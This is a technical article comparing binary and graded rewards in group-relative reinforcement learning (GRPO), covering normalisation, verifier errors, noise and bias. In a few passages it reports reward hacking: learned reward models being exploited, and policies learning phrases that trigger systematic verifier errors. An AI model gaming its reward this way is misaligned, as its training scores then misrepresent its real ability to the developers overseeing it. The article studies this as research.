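# Graded scores and binary correctness as rewards in group-relative reinforcement learning

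## Group-relative training and its two kinds of reward

Group-relative reinforcement learning trains a language model by comparing several of its own answers to the same prompt. A scorer gives each answer a numerical reward, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The best-known algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a language model for mathematics. Training on automatically checked answers, often with GRPO, now underlies most open reasoning models, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of what happens when the checks are wrong.

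The reward can be binary, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or graded, such as the probability that a second model assigns to the answer being right. GRPO works with either without modification, but the choice affects which answers the training step reinforces and how strongly. It may also affect which flaws in the scorer the trained model can exploit.

### One training step

A training step starts from a prompt, such as a competition problem. The model being trained, called the policy, writes G separate answers, called rollouts, which together form the group. The answers differ because the policy draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its own probabilities. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question, and *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 16.

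A verifier, meaning whatever checks the answers, then assigns each rollout i a reward rᵢ. GRPO converts the rewards into advantages. It subtracts the group's average reward from each one (mean-centring) and divides the result by the spread of the rewards within the group (standard-deviation division):

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

The advantage Aᵢ is the signed weight of rollout i in the update. For each rollout the training code computes the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of that exact text fastest. It multiplies this gradient by Aᵢ and averages over the group. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write the bare update as

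Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, η for the learning rate, and π(yᵢ | x) for the probability that the policy gives to rollout yᵢ after prompt x. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. When the reward comes only at the end of the answer, every token in the rollout carries the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to a detour.

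The algorithm also has two safeguards, clipping and a KL penalty. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a set fraction away from its value at sampling time. The KL penalty grows as the policy's output distribution drifts from that of a reference model, typically an earlier copy of the policy.

GRPO's predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), takes its baseline from a second network that learns to predict the reward. That network is usually about as large as the policy, and it must make a prediction at every token even though the reward usually comes only at the last one. GRPO uses the average reward of a group instead, which saves the memory and computation the second network would need.

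Suppose the reward is binary and one of eight rollouts is correct. The mean reward is 1/8 = 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. The correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331 ≈ +2.65, and each wrong one gets −0.125 / 0.331 ≈ −0.38. The eight advantages sum to zero, as they always do. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) gives the general form, in which a correct rollout has advantage √((1−p)/p) and a wrong one has −√(p/(1−p)) when a share p of the rollouts is correct. If seven of the eight are correct, each correct rollout therefore gets about +0.38 and the wrong one gets about −2.65.

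If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every centred reward is zero and the group yields no update. Such a zero-variance group costs as much to sample as any other group. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator so that the division does not fail.)

### Where the two kinds of reward come from

A binary reward is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. In mathematics, the verifier is usually a program. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the program parses the final answer, simplifies it and tests whether it is equivalent to a reference answer, using symbolic algebra where necessary. For code, the verifier runs the submitted program against a set of tests.

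A soft score is a graded reward, usually between 0 and 1. The soft score most closely related to a binary verdict is the probability from which that verdict is sampled. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a language model as a judge. They gave it the question, an expert's reference answer and the last line of the rollout, and instructed it to output only 1 or 0. The sampled token is the binary reward, and the probability the judge gave to "1" is the soft score. If that probability is 0.7 and "0" has the remaining 0.3, the binary reward is 1 in seven out of ten samples on average, while the soft score is always 0.7. The two rewards have the same average, and the soft score only removes the randomness of sampling the verdict.

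A reward model is trained on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, by minimising −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between two scores enters this formula, so the scores have no natural zero and need not stay between 0 and 1. Tao and colleagues tried cut-offs from 1 to 7 when they turned one mathematical reward model's scores into verdicts. Mean-centring removes any constant offset in the scores for a prompt, which is one reason why *DeepSeekMath* describes group comparison as a good match for reward models.

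Graded scores can also come from partial credit. In *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a language model breaks each prompt into a checklist of requirements before training. A judge then marks each item yes or no, and the reward is the fraction passed. In one of the paper's examples, the response must consist of three bullet points, mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". A response that meets two of these requirements earns 2/3, while an all-or-nothing check would give it 0.

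Some methods use the policy's own probabilities instead of an outside scorer. Gupta and Joshi mention rewards equal to the probability that the policy assigns to a reference answer. Other methods use no reference answer and reward the policy's confidence in its own output.

In the process-supervision variant from *DeepSeekMath*, a reward model scores the end of every reasoning step, and the algorithm normalises all the step scores in the group together. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. Tokens in the same rollout can therefore receive different advantages, which is not possible with a single score at the end.

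### Three distinctions that often run together

A reward can be graded or binary, it can come from a fixed rule or a trained model, and its scorer may or may not have a reference answer to compare with. These properties vary independently, and all eight combinations exist, although discussions of "verifiable" versus "model-based" rewards tend to conflate the three.

| Reward | Scale | Scorer | Reference answer | Described by |
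|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the known answer to a maths problem | Binary | Rule | Yes | Guo and colleagues |
| Check that the output follows a required format | Binary | Rule | No | Mroueh |
| Word overlap with the reference (Jaccard similarity) | Graded | Rule | Yes | Su and colleagues |
| Share of the reasoning written in the target language | Graded | Rule | No | Guo and colleagues |
| Judge's 0-or-1 verdict against an expert's answer | Binary | Learned | Yes | Su and colleagues |
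| Judge's yes-or-no verdict on a whole response | Binary | Learned | No | Dash and colleagues |
| Judge's probability for "1" | Graded | Learned | Yes | Su and colleagues |
| Reward model's scalar | Graded | Learned | No | Tao and colleagues |

Replacing a maths-answer rule with a reward model changes the reward's scale, the scorer, and whether the scorer sees a reference answer, so a difference in the trained policy could come from any of the three. The two judge rewards of Su and colleagues differ only in scale, so comparing them is a much cleaner test of the effect of grading.

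### Verifier errors and the index J

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. A string-matching rule that expects "1/2" and rejects "0.5" commits a false negative. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers accepted, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of right answers rejected. Youden's index, a standard measure from statistics, combines them:

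J = 1 − FPR − FNR

A perfect verifier has J = 1. At J = 0, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts carry no information. Below 0, it favours wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language-model verifier produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. If these percentages are read as error rates, J is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language-model verifier.

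The index earns its place through one line of algebra. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and suppose that errors strike at random once c is fixed. The expected reward is then

E[r | c] = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) · c = FPR + J · c

Mean-centring removes the constant FPR, because every rollout in the group shares it, and leaves the true signal c multiplied by J. After dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, Rad and colleagues find an expected gap of J/σ between the advantages of right and wrong answers.

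How much harm this scaling does depends partly on whether training includes a KL penalty. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, which leave out the penalty, any J above zero eventually drives the share of wrong answers to zero, and noise only changes how long that takes. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificially corrupted rewards, accuracy on held-out problems rose for positive J and fell for negative J. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, keep the KL penalty in their analysis and find that noise leaves the policy at a strictly lower final accuracy. The two results are compatible because a weakened reward signal can still eliminate wrong answers when nothing opposes it, but leads to a lower final accuracy when the penalty keeps pulling the policy back towards the reference model.

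The assumption that errors are random matters a lot here. Gupta and Joshi separate random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the response, such as its format or a particular phrase. A policy can learn to produce a phrase that causes a systematic error, but it has no way to learn to cause a random one.

The algebra extends to soft scores. If right answers score m₁ on average and wrong answers m₀, the expected score is m₀ + (m₁ − m₀) · c, and the gap m₁ − m₀ replaces J. These averages leave out differences among wrong answers. If a binary verifier's errors are random, every wrong answer has the same expected reward, so the policy gains nothing by exchanging one wrong answer for another. A soft score usually ranks some wrong answers above others, which may move the policy towards right answers or towards answers the scorer overrates.

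### From learned scores to rules and partly back

GRPO was first used with graded rewards. *DeepSeekMath* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions and scored its rollouts with a learned reward model. That reward model had been trained on rule-based judgments of whether answers were correct, so its graded scores were in effect approximations of binary ones. GRPO training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

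In a smaller experiment, GRPO beat a method that reinforced every correct answer equally and ignored incorrect ones. The team credited part of GRPO's advantage to weighting answers by the size of their reward, but the comparison does not isolate that factor, because GRPO also penalised bad answers and the other method did not.

A year later, Guo and colleagues dropped the learned reward model for reasoning tasks. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rule-based rewards for a correct final answer and for the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. They chose rules partly because they had observed that learned reward models were susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. In reward hacking, the training reward rises through a flaw in the reward model while the true reward stalls or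 falls. They added that retraining reward models takes substantial computation and complicates the pipeline.

The only evidence of hacking they publish is a plot in which a helpfulness reward model's score rises during training while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, declines. That reward model was trained on preferences between answers to non-reasoning prompts, so the plot shows a learned preference score failing. It doesn't show how a graded score for correctness would have performed.

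Guo and colleagues still used some model scores and graded rewards. For the final DeepSeek-R1, they used reward models to score responses to general requests for helpfulness and harmlessness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the second training stage, because longer training with these models risked reward hacking. They also added a rule-based graded reward equal to the proportion of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language.

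Rules of this kind cannot check every answer. Guo and colleagues excluded mathematical proofs from their training data because their correctness is hard to determine. Su and colleagues found that only 60.3% of real mathematics exam questions, and 45.4% of exam questions drawn from many subjects, had a single numerical answer that a rule could check. For the rest, in fields such as medicine, economics and education, they returned to scoring with a model, which could consult an expert's reference answer. Tao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, also returned to a reward model, for mathematics with awkward answer formats, but used a rule-based check to limit the range of its scores. Dash and colleagues, at the company Cohere, relied least on reference answers. They worked on instruction following, where many different responses can be correct and the judge can assess them only against the requirements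 in the prompt.

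## What group normalisation does to binary and graded scores

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With binary rewards, the advantages of right and wrong answers then depend only on the share of right answers in the group. With graded scores, the advantages depend on the relative spacing of the scores but not on the absolute size of the gaps. This matters most when every answer in a group is wrong, because the scores may differ by only a few hundredths and still produce advantages as large as those in a group whose scores are far apart.

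### Binary rewards

When a share p of the G rollouts is right, the advantages √((1 − p)/p) for a right answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one follow from the variance of the rewards. The mean reward is p, so each right answer lies 1 − p above the mean and each wrong answer lies p below it. The variance is the average of the squared distances:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If a fraction p of the answers in a group are correct, subtracting the mean reward leaves 1 − p for a correct answer and −p for an incorrect one. Dividing these by the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), gives the advantages. The rarer outcome gets the advantage with the larger magnitude.

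The squared advantages sum to G, because there are pG right answers and (1 − p)G wrong ones:

pG · (1 − p)/p + (1 − p)G · p/(1 − p) = (1 − p)G + pG = G

For graded scores, as for binary ones, dividing by the standard deviation sets the average squared advantage to 1 in any group whose rewards differ.

Equal totals do not mean equal updates, since the pushes from different answers partly cancel. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the exact update for a group with k right answers:

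g = σ · (s₊ − s₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Here s₊ is the average log-probability gradient of the right answers and s₋ is that of the wrong ones. The factor σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, which GRPO divides by. Without the division, the factor would be σ². A group with one right answer in eight has σ ≈ 0.33 and an evenly split group has σ = 0.5, so the lopsided group has 66% of the even group's weight under GRPO and 44% without the division.

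Bay and Yearick apply this formula to two well-known variants. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") drops the division, so its update has the factor σ². DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) keeps the division but replaces zero-variance groups with newly sampled ones. Both variants include other changes, which matter when comparing their results.

### The objective under binary reward

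Averaged over many groups, mean-centring alone moves the policy in the direction that raises the success rate p fastest. (From here on, p is the policy's true success rate on a prompt, which the share of right answers in a group estimates.) With the division, GRPO climbs a different function of p. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, identified it by replacing the group's mean and standard deviation with their true values. The average update is then ∇p / √(p(1 − p)). Since the derivative of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), this update is the gradient of

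2 arcsin √p

The function rises with p, so on a single prompt it has the same best policy as p itself, but it changes how training divides effort between prompts. Its slope is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%, so a one-point improvement on a very hard or very easy prompt counts more than twice as much as one on a medium prompt. Bay and Yearick calculated that on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, dividing by the standard deviation raises the share of the gradient that goes to extreme prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%. It is an open question whether that is desirable, and Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any such function to plain p.

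Small groups weaken this extra emphasis. With eight rollouts, Bay and Yearick find that a prompt with a 50% success rate gets 93% of the idealised gradient, but one with a 5% success rate gets only 54%. Reaching 95% of the idealised gradient takes 11 rollouts for the first prompt and 69 for the second.

Mroueh added the KL penalty and worked out how the success rate changes from round to round. His analysis leaves out clipping and assumes that each round finds the best possible policy given the previous round's advantages. That policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(A/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where β is the strength of the penalty. The odds of a right answer therefore grow by a factor that depends on the gap between the two advantages, and this gap is 1/√(p(1 − p) + ε), with ε the small constant in the denominator. The success rate pₙ after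 round n is

pₙ = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p_ref)/p_ref) · exp(−1/(β√(pₙ₋₁(1 − pₙ₋₁) + ε))))

where p_ref is the reference model's success rate.

With β = 1, a negligible ε and a reference model that succeeds 10% of the time, the success rate rises from 10% to 76%, falls to 53%, and then settles at about 45%. It overshoots because each round starts again from the reference model but uses advantages from the previous policy, and the gap between those advantages shrinks from 3.3 at a 10% success rate to 2.3 at 76%. With β = 0.1, the exponent is at least 20 in size, and the success rate reaches almost 100% in one round. Mroueh proved that the level where the success rate settles is always above p_ref if p_ref is not zero.

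### Graded scores lose their scale

A group of graded scores has no single number equivalent to p. Multiplying every score in a group by a positive number a and then adding a constant b changes the mean to a · mean + b and the standard deviation to a · std. Subtracting the mean cancels b, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels a, so every advantage stays the same.

The scores 0, 0.5 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.408, which gives advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. The scores 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 give the same advantages, because each group is divided by its own standard deviation. The policy therefore receives an equally strong update whether the scores range from hopeless to perfect or barely differ. The small constant in the denominator makes a noticeable difference only when the scores are nearly identical. The division also cancels a small coefficient on a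 partial-credit score when every attempt in a group fails and only that score varies, which happens in agent training.

Binary rewards lose their scale too, but they have only one gap, between 0 and 1. All right answers in a group therefore share one advantage and all wrong answers share another, and the division can only make the contrast between them stronger or weaker. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any group size of two or more, the expected update still points along the gradient of the success rate.

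For graded rewards, Yang and colleagues gave a counterexample. A policy chooses among three answers with rewards 0, 1 and 3. It has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each answer, and it currently picks each answer with probability 1/3. The average reward is 4/3. The gradient for each logit is the answer's probability times the distance of its reward from the average, so the steepest way to raise the expected reward is to move the three logits in proportion to

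(−4, −1, 5) / 9

Now let GRPO sample groups of two. Whenever the two rewards differ, the higher one gets +1 and the lower one gets −1, whether the gap is 1, 2 or 3. Only the sign of the gap survives. The middle answer beats the worst one as often as it loses to the best one, and both results now count equally, so the pushes on it cancel. The expected update is

(−2, 0, 2) / 9

The true gradient lowers the middle answer's logit, but the normalised update leaves it unchanged. The two directions are only about 11 degrees apart, so the normalised update still raises the expected reward in this example.

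With a more lopsided policy, the update can lower the expected reward. Suppose the rewards are 0, 0.99 and 1, and the policy picks these answers with probabilities 0.04, 0.80 and 0.16. The middle answer loses to the best answer four times as often as it beats the worst one, and normalisation gives a loss by 0.01 the same weight as a win by 0.99. By the same arithmetic as before, the expected update moves the three logits by −0.038, −0.096 and +0.134 for a learning rate of 1. The middle logit falls further than the worst one, so some of the middle answer's probability shifts to the worst answer, and the expected reward drops slightly. With mean-centring only, the middle logit would rise.

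The distortion arises because the standard deviation depends on which answers are in each group. The expected update comes close to the true direction in large groups, where the standard deviation varies little, but is further off in groups of four or eight.

### When every answer is wrong

Under binary reward, the probability that a group has zero variance, with all G answers right or all wrong, is

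p^G + (1 − p)^G

If each answer has probability p = 0.1 of being correct, the probability that a group of G = 8 answers is all correct or all wrong is 0.1⁸ + 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, so about 43% of groups yield no update. For the same group size, the share is below 1% at p = 0.5 and 92% at p = 0.01.

Zero-variance groups are usually more common than the average success rate suggests, because the policy solves many prompts nearly always or nearly never. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that 90% of groups of two had zero variance when Qwen3.5-9B was tested on GSM8K's grade-school mathematics problems. The figure would have been 56% if every prompt had had the average success rate of 32.5%. Bay and Yearick put the share at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math.

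Graded scores seldom tie exactly, so nearly all of these groups would produce an update. Two groups of four answers illustrate the drawback. In the first, two right answers score 0.95 and 0.90, and two wrong answers score 0.10 and 0.05. In the second, all four answers are wrong and score 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.10.

| Group | Answer | Score | Binary reward, normalised | Graded score, normalised | Graded score, mean-centred only |
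|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Right | 0.95 | +1 | +1.06 | +0.45 |
| Mixed | Right | 0.90 | +1 | +0.94 | +0.40 |
| Mixed | Wrong | 0.10 | −1 | −0.94 | −0.40 |
| Mixed | Wrong | 0.05 | −1 | −1.06 | −0.45 |
| All wrong | Wrong | 0.02 | 0 | −0.97 | −0.03 |
| All wrong | Wrong | 0.03 | 0 | −0.65 | −0.02 |
| All wrong | Wrong | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All wrong | Wrong | 0.10 | 0 | +1.62 | +0.05 |

In the mixed group, graded scores give advantages close to the +1 and −1 of binary reward. In the all-wrong group, the answer that scored 0.10 gets an advantage of +1.62, which is more than either right answer gets in the mixed group. Normalisation divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.426 in the mixed group and 0.031 in the all-wrong group, so it magnifies score differences about 14 times as much in the all-wrong group.

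With mean-centring only, the best wrong answer still gets a positive advantage, but it is one ninth of the best right answer's. These four answers all have similarly low scores, so the update is correspondingly small.

Reinforcing the best of several wrong answers is sometimes useful. The answer that scored 0.10 might contain most of a correct solution, and a policy that never succeeds on a prompt has nothing else to learn from. But the answer might also have scored 0.10 because it was longer or sounded more confident. The formula gives it the same advantage in both cases, so whether reinforcing it helps depends on how well the scorer ranks wrong answers, which is different from how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

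DAPO's filter offers no help here, as the scores differ and the group counts as informative.

### A fixed reference point

There is a way to learn from all-wrong groups without ranking the answers in them. Nie and colleagues kept the binary reward r but replaced the group's average with a fixed reference point, so that the advantage is

A = 2r − 1

A right answer always gets +1 and a wrong one −1. When every answer in a group is wrong, the update lowers the probability of all the sampled answers, which leaves more probability for answers the policy did not sample, some of which are right. Nie and colleagues proved that, in expectation, updates from these groups raise the chance that at least one of G answers is right.

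The paper's experiments trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K for 200 steps, with groups of four and seven random seeds per experiment. The model started at 25.5% accuracy on the test problems. After training, it averaged 28.4% with normalised group advantages and 73.8% with the fixed reference point. The paper calls its baseline "DrGRPO", but this version still divides by the standard deviation. In one baseline run, 69% of the logged groups had zero reward variance, and in most of those every answer was wrong.

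The size of the gap needs explaining because the two methods' expected updates point in the same direction. At a success rate of 25%, the expected update is 2.0 times the gradient of p with the fixed reference point and 1.4 times with the baseline. A third method, which gave each answer in an all-wrong group −1/4, had an expected update of only 1.0 times the gradient but still reached 45.9%. Nie and colleagues conclude that what matters is whether all-wrong and all-right groups contribute at all.

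The very small batches probably made the problem worse. The run logged 800 groups over 200 steps, or four per step. If zero-variance groups occur independently, about 23% of the steps would have had no usable group. Doubling the group size to eight also closed most of the gap, with the baseline reaching 81.7% and the fixed reference point 85.8%. The collapse at G = 4 is therefore evidence of a risk with small groups, and weaker evidence about GRPO at the group sizes of 16 or 64 that DeepSeek used.

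A binary reward can produce updates even when every answer in a group is wrong. A fixed reference point could also be used with graded scores. The four wrong answers that score between 0.02 and 0.10 would then get advantages between −0.96 and −0.80, so the update would discourage all of them, though it would discourage the highest-scoring one slightly less.

### Noise and outliers

Real scorers also give somewhat different scores to answers of equal quality. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write the score of answer i as

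rᵢ = fᵢ + εᵢ

where fᵢ is the answer's real quality and εᵢ is random noise with variance τ². The variance of the scores in a group is then about Var(f) + τ², and the division rescales it to 1. Noise makes up a share τ² / (Var(f) + τ²) of the result.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.03. It would make up about 0.5% of the score variance in the mixed group above (0.181), but could make up 95% in the all-wrong group (0.00095). The all-wrong group would then give the policy an update of ordinary strength in an almost random direction.

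Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, a study of agents that act over many turns, derived a lower limit on the error that such noise causes. They compared the gradient estimate from G rollouts with the true gradient, using mean-centring and no division. The expected squared error is at least

(τ² / G) · S

where S is the average squared length of the log-probability gradient. This floor does not fall when the answers become more alike in quality. Only more rollouts or a less noisy scorer can lower it. The true gradient does shrink, since its length is at most √S times the spread of real quality. The ratio of signal to error is therefore at most √G times the spread of real quality divided by τ. With four rollouts, a real spread of 0.01 and noise of 0.03, the ratio cannot exceed 0.67.

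The division multiplies signal and noise by the same factor, so their ratio within a group does not change. The harm comes when a training step averages over many prompts, because a group whose score differences are mostly noise gets as much total squared advantage as a group with clear differences.

One remedy is to drop low-variance groups before the update. Wang and colleagues rank the prompts in each batch by reward variance and keep the highest. With GRPO, this raised the average success rate over four tasks from 67.5% to 71.2%. In a separate test on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, training only on the quarter of prompts with the highest variance reached 21.1%, compared with 11.0% for the lowest quarter. But noise also adds variance, so a noisy prompt can pass the filter. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice, the filter's benefit disappeared when at least 80% of the movement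 was random.

Outliers cause a different problem. One large score can increase the standard deviation so much that it nearly erases the differences among the other answers' advantages. If the top score in the all-wrong group were 0.95 instead of 0.10, the advantages of the other three answers would change from −0.97, −0.65 and 0 to −0.61, −0.59 and −0.54. The outlier would get +1.73. A binary reward with one right answer in four gives nearly the same result, with +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each of the others.

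When one score in a group is an outlier, dividing by the group's standard deviation shrinks the differences among the other answers. This loses nothing of value if the outlying score is correct, but if the scorer has made a mistake, the whole group's update reinforces it. The division does limit the damage, since no advantage in a group of G can exceed √(G − 1). Subtracting only the mean preserves the differences among the other answers in full, but a reward model with an unbounded scale can then give a single answer an advantage of any size.

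### What happened without the division

These arguments suggest dropping the division when the scores are graded and noisy. Li and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts with scores from a reward model. Without the division, the model won more comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4o judges answers to general requests, and its answers were slightly more varied. They report that the division made little difference on mathematics with a binary reward. This fits the noise argument, although the two experiments differ in task and model as well as reward type.

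Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, got a much worse result. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call external software tools, with four rollouts per question and a reward that is the sum of two parts. The first part is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise. The second is a graded score from −3 to 3 for how well the tool calls match the correct ones. Without the division, the model never lastingly learned the format, and none of its test outputs followed it.

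Wang and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter model. Their comparison isolates the effect of group normalisation less well, because Dr. GRPO also changes how answer length affects the update.

| Experiment | Reward | Measure | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, general requests | Graded, reward model | Length-controlled win rate | 48.7% | 52.6% |
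| Liu and colleagues, tool calls | Binary format plus graded correctness | Correct format | 76.3% | 0% |
| Liu and colleagues, tool calls | Binary format plus graded correctness | Accuracy | 30.2% | 29.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, Sokoban | Graded | Peak success rate | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, MetaMathQA | Graded, less for later attempts | Peak success rate | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | Binary | Peak success rate | 95.7% | 96.5% |
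| Wang and colleagues, FrozenLake | Binary | Peak success rate | 70.9% | 23.2% |

The results do not consistently depend on whether the reward is binary or graded. The only clear gain from dropping the division came with a reward model's scores, as the noise argument predicts. But Wang and colleagues' two graded tasks show no difference, and the largest loss in success rate came with a binary reward.

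Liu and colleagues suggest that removing the division by the standard deviation made training unstable. The scales of their two rewards suggest a further explanation. If all tool calls in a group of four score the same and half of the answers have the right format, the centred rewards are +0.5 and −0.5. If all answers have the same format, but half of the tool calls score 3 and half score −3, the centred rewards are +3 and −3. Dividing by the standard deviation turns both pairs into +1 and −1, so differences in format count as much as differences in correctness. Without the division, differences in format have one sixth of the weight and may have too little effect on training.

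GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results, then normalises the sums across the whole batch. It reached 80.7% correct format and 32.8% accuracy. Normalising the rewards separately also preserves distinctions that GRPO loses. With two binary rewards and two rollouts, GRPO gives the same advantages to a pair with totals of 0 and 1 as to a pair with totals of 0 and 2. Before the batch-wide step, GDPO gives the second pair advantages twice as large as the first pair's.

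GDPO does not solve the problem of noisy grades, however. It normalises each reward separately, which removes differences in scale, so a graded score that varies only because of noise gets as much weight in the group as the correctness reward, unless the designer gives it a smaller weight after normalisation.

Some developers of graded rewards leave the division out. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) did so in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, where they trained four models on a combination of checklist scores, a judge's overall mark and programmed checks. The models' average benchmark scores rose by between 4.7 and 8.7 points, which shows that training can work without the division but not how much omitting it contributed to the gains.

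### Bias under continuous scores

Noise makes individual updates unreliable, while bias makes them wrong on average. Mean-centring has a mild bias, because each answer's own reward is part of the average that GRPO subtracts from it. Subtracting the average of the other G − 1 rewards would give an unbiased estimate of the gradient. Bay and Yearick show that the two versions differ only by a constant factor:

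rᵢ − mean(all) = (1 − 1/G) · (rᵢ − mean(others))

The identity holds for any rewards, binary or graded. With eight rollouts, the expected update points in the right direction but is 7/8 of its proper length, which a slightly higher learning rate corrects. But the division can change the update's direction under graded scores, as the three-answer example shows.

A second bias appears in the subset of groups that produce an update. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) begins with binary rewards. A prompt with a 10% success rate and eight rollouts yields an update only if the group contains both right and wrong answers. In those groups, the average share of right answers is 17.6%, so GRPO subtracts too much on average and gives right answers to hard prompts too little credit. On easy prompts the error is reversed, and wrong answers get too small a penalty.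 Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove this bias. The average error in the mean-centred advantages is zero only when all groups are counted, including those with zero variance.

For continuous scores between 0 and 1, they consider a trainer that keeps a group only if two of its scores differ by more than some threshold. The error in the mean-centred advantage is the true average score minus the average score in the groups it keeps. The sign of this error is certain only at the extremes. The advantages are too low if the true average is at most the threshold divided by the group size G, and too high if it is at least 1 minus that amount.

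Continuous scores can therefore avoid this bias. If the threshold is zero and the scores never tie, every group produces an update, so the groups that contribute are no longer a biased selection. However, all-wrong groups with scores a few hundredths apart also contribute. Filtering them out by their variance, as Wang and colleagues do, reduces the noise but can bring the selection bias back.

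## A verifier's probability compared with its yes-or-no verdict

The most direct way to test grading is to train one policy on a judge's yes-or-no verdicts and another on the same judge's probabilities. Su and colleagues did this with exam questions from dozens of subjects. Training on the probabilities produced the better policy in most of their runs on those questions, by up to 5.3 percentage points, but made almost no difference in mathematics.

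### One judge, two rewards

For a question x, a reference answer a and the last line y_last of a rollout, let J be the judge's probability distribution over its output token. The binary reward comes from a sampled token c:

r_binary = 1 if c = 1, otherwise 0, where c is a draw from J(· | x, a, y_last)

The soft score uses the distribution directly:

r_soft = J(1) / (J(0) + J(1))

The denominator removes any probability the judge gives to other tokens. The preprint of the same work, *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025), used J(1) when the sampled token was 1 and 1 − J(0) when it was 0. The two definitions agree if the judge puts all its probability on 0 and 1.

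The two judges were the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and a 7-billion-parameter verifier that Su and colleagues distilled from it. They first trained a policy on 40,000 questions with the large model's verdicts as rewards, sampling four rollouts per question. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all 160,000 rollouts to predict the verdict from the question, the reference answer and the response. They excluded those 40,000 questions from the later experiments.

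The verifier saw only 0s and 1s as labels, but its output is still a meaningful probability. Fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy

−c · log q − (1 − c) · log(1 − q)

where q is the verifier's probability for "1". If the teacher accepts a share s of answers of some kind, the average loss is lowest at q = s. The soft score therefore estimates how often the 72B model would accept such an answer, and it inherits the teacher's mistakes.

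The questions came from ExamQA, a collection of 638,000 college-level questions from Chinese multiple-choice exams. Su and colleagues removed the wrong options, so the policy had to write its own answer, and translated the rest into English. In each run, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, and they tested it on 6,000 others.

Su and colleagues used several training algorithms. REINFORCE, the oldest, multiplies each rollout's log-probability gradient by its reward. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) first subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts for the same question, which is the same as mean-centring up to a constant factor. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. They used eight rollouts per question for GRPO and four for the other algorithms, because they found GRPO unstable with four. The different rollout counts make comparisons between algorithms uneven,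 but they don't affect a comparison of the two rewards under the same algorithm.

### What sampling the verdict adds

If the judge gives a rollout probability q, the sampled verdict b has mean q and variance q(1 − q). The soft score is q itself, so it has no variance once the rollout is fixed.

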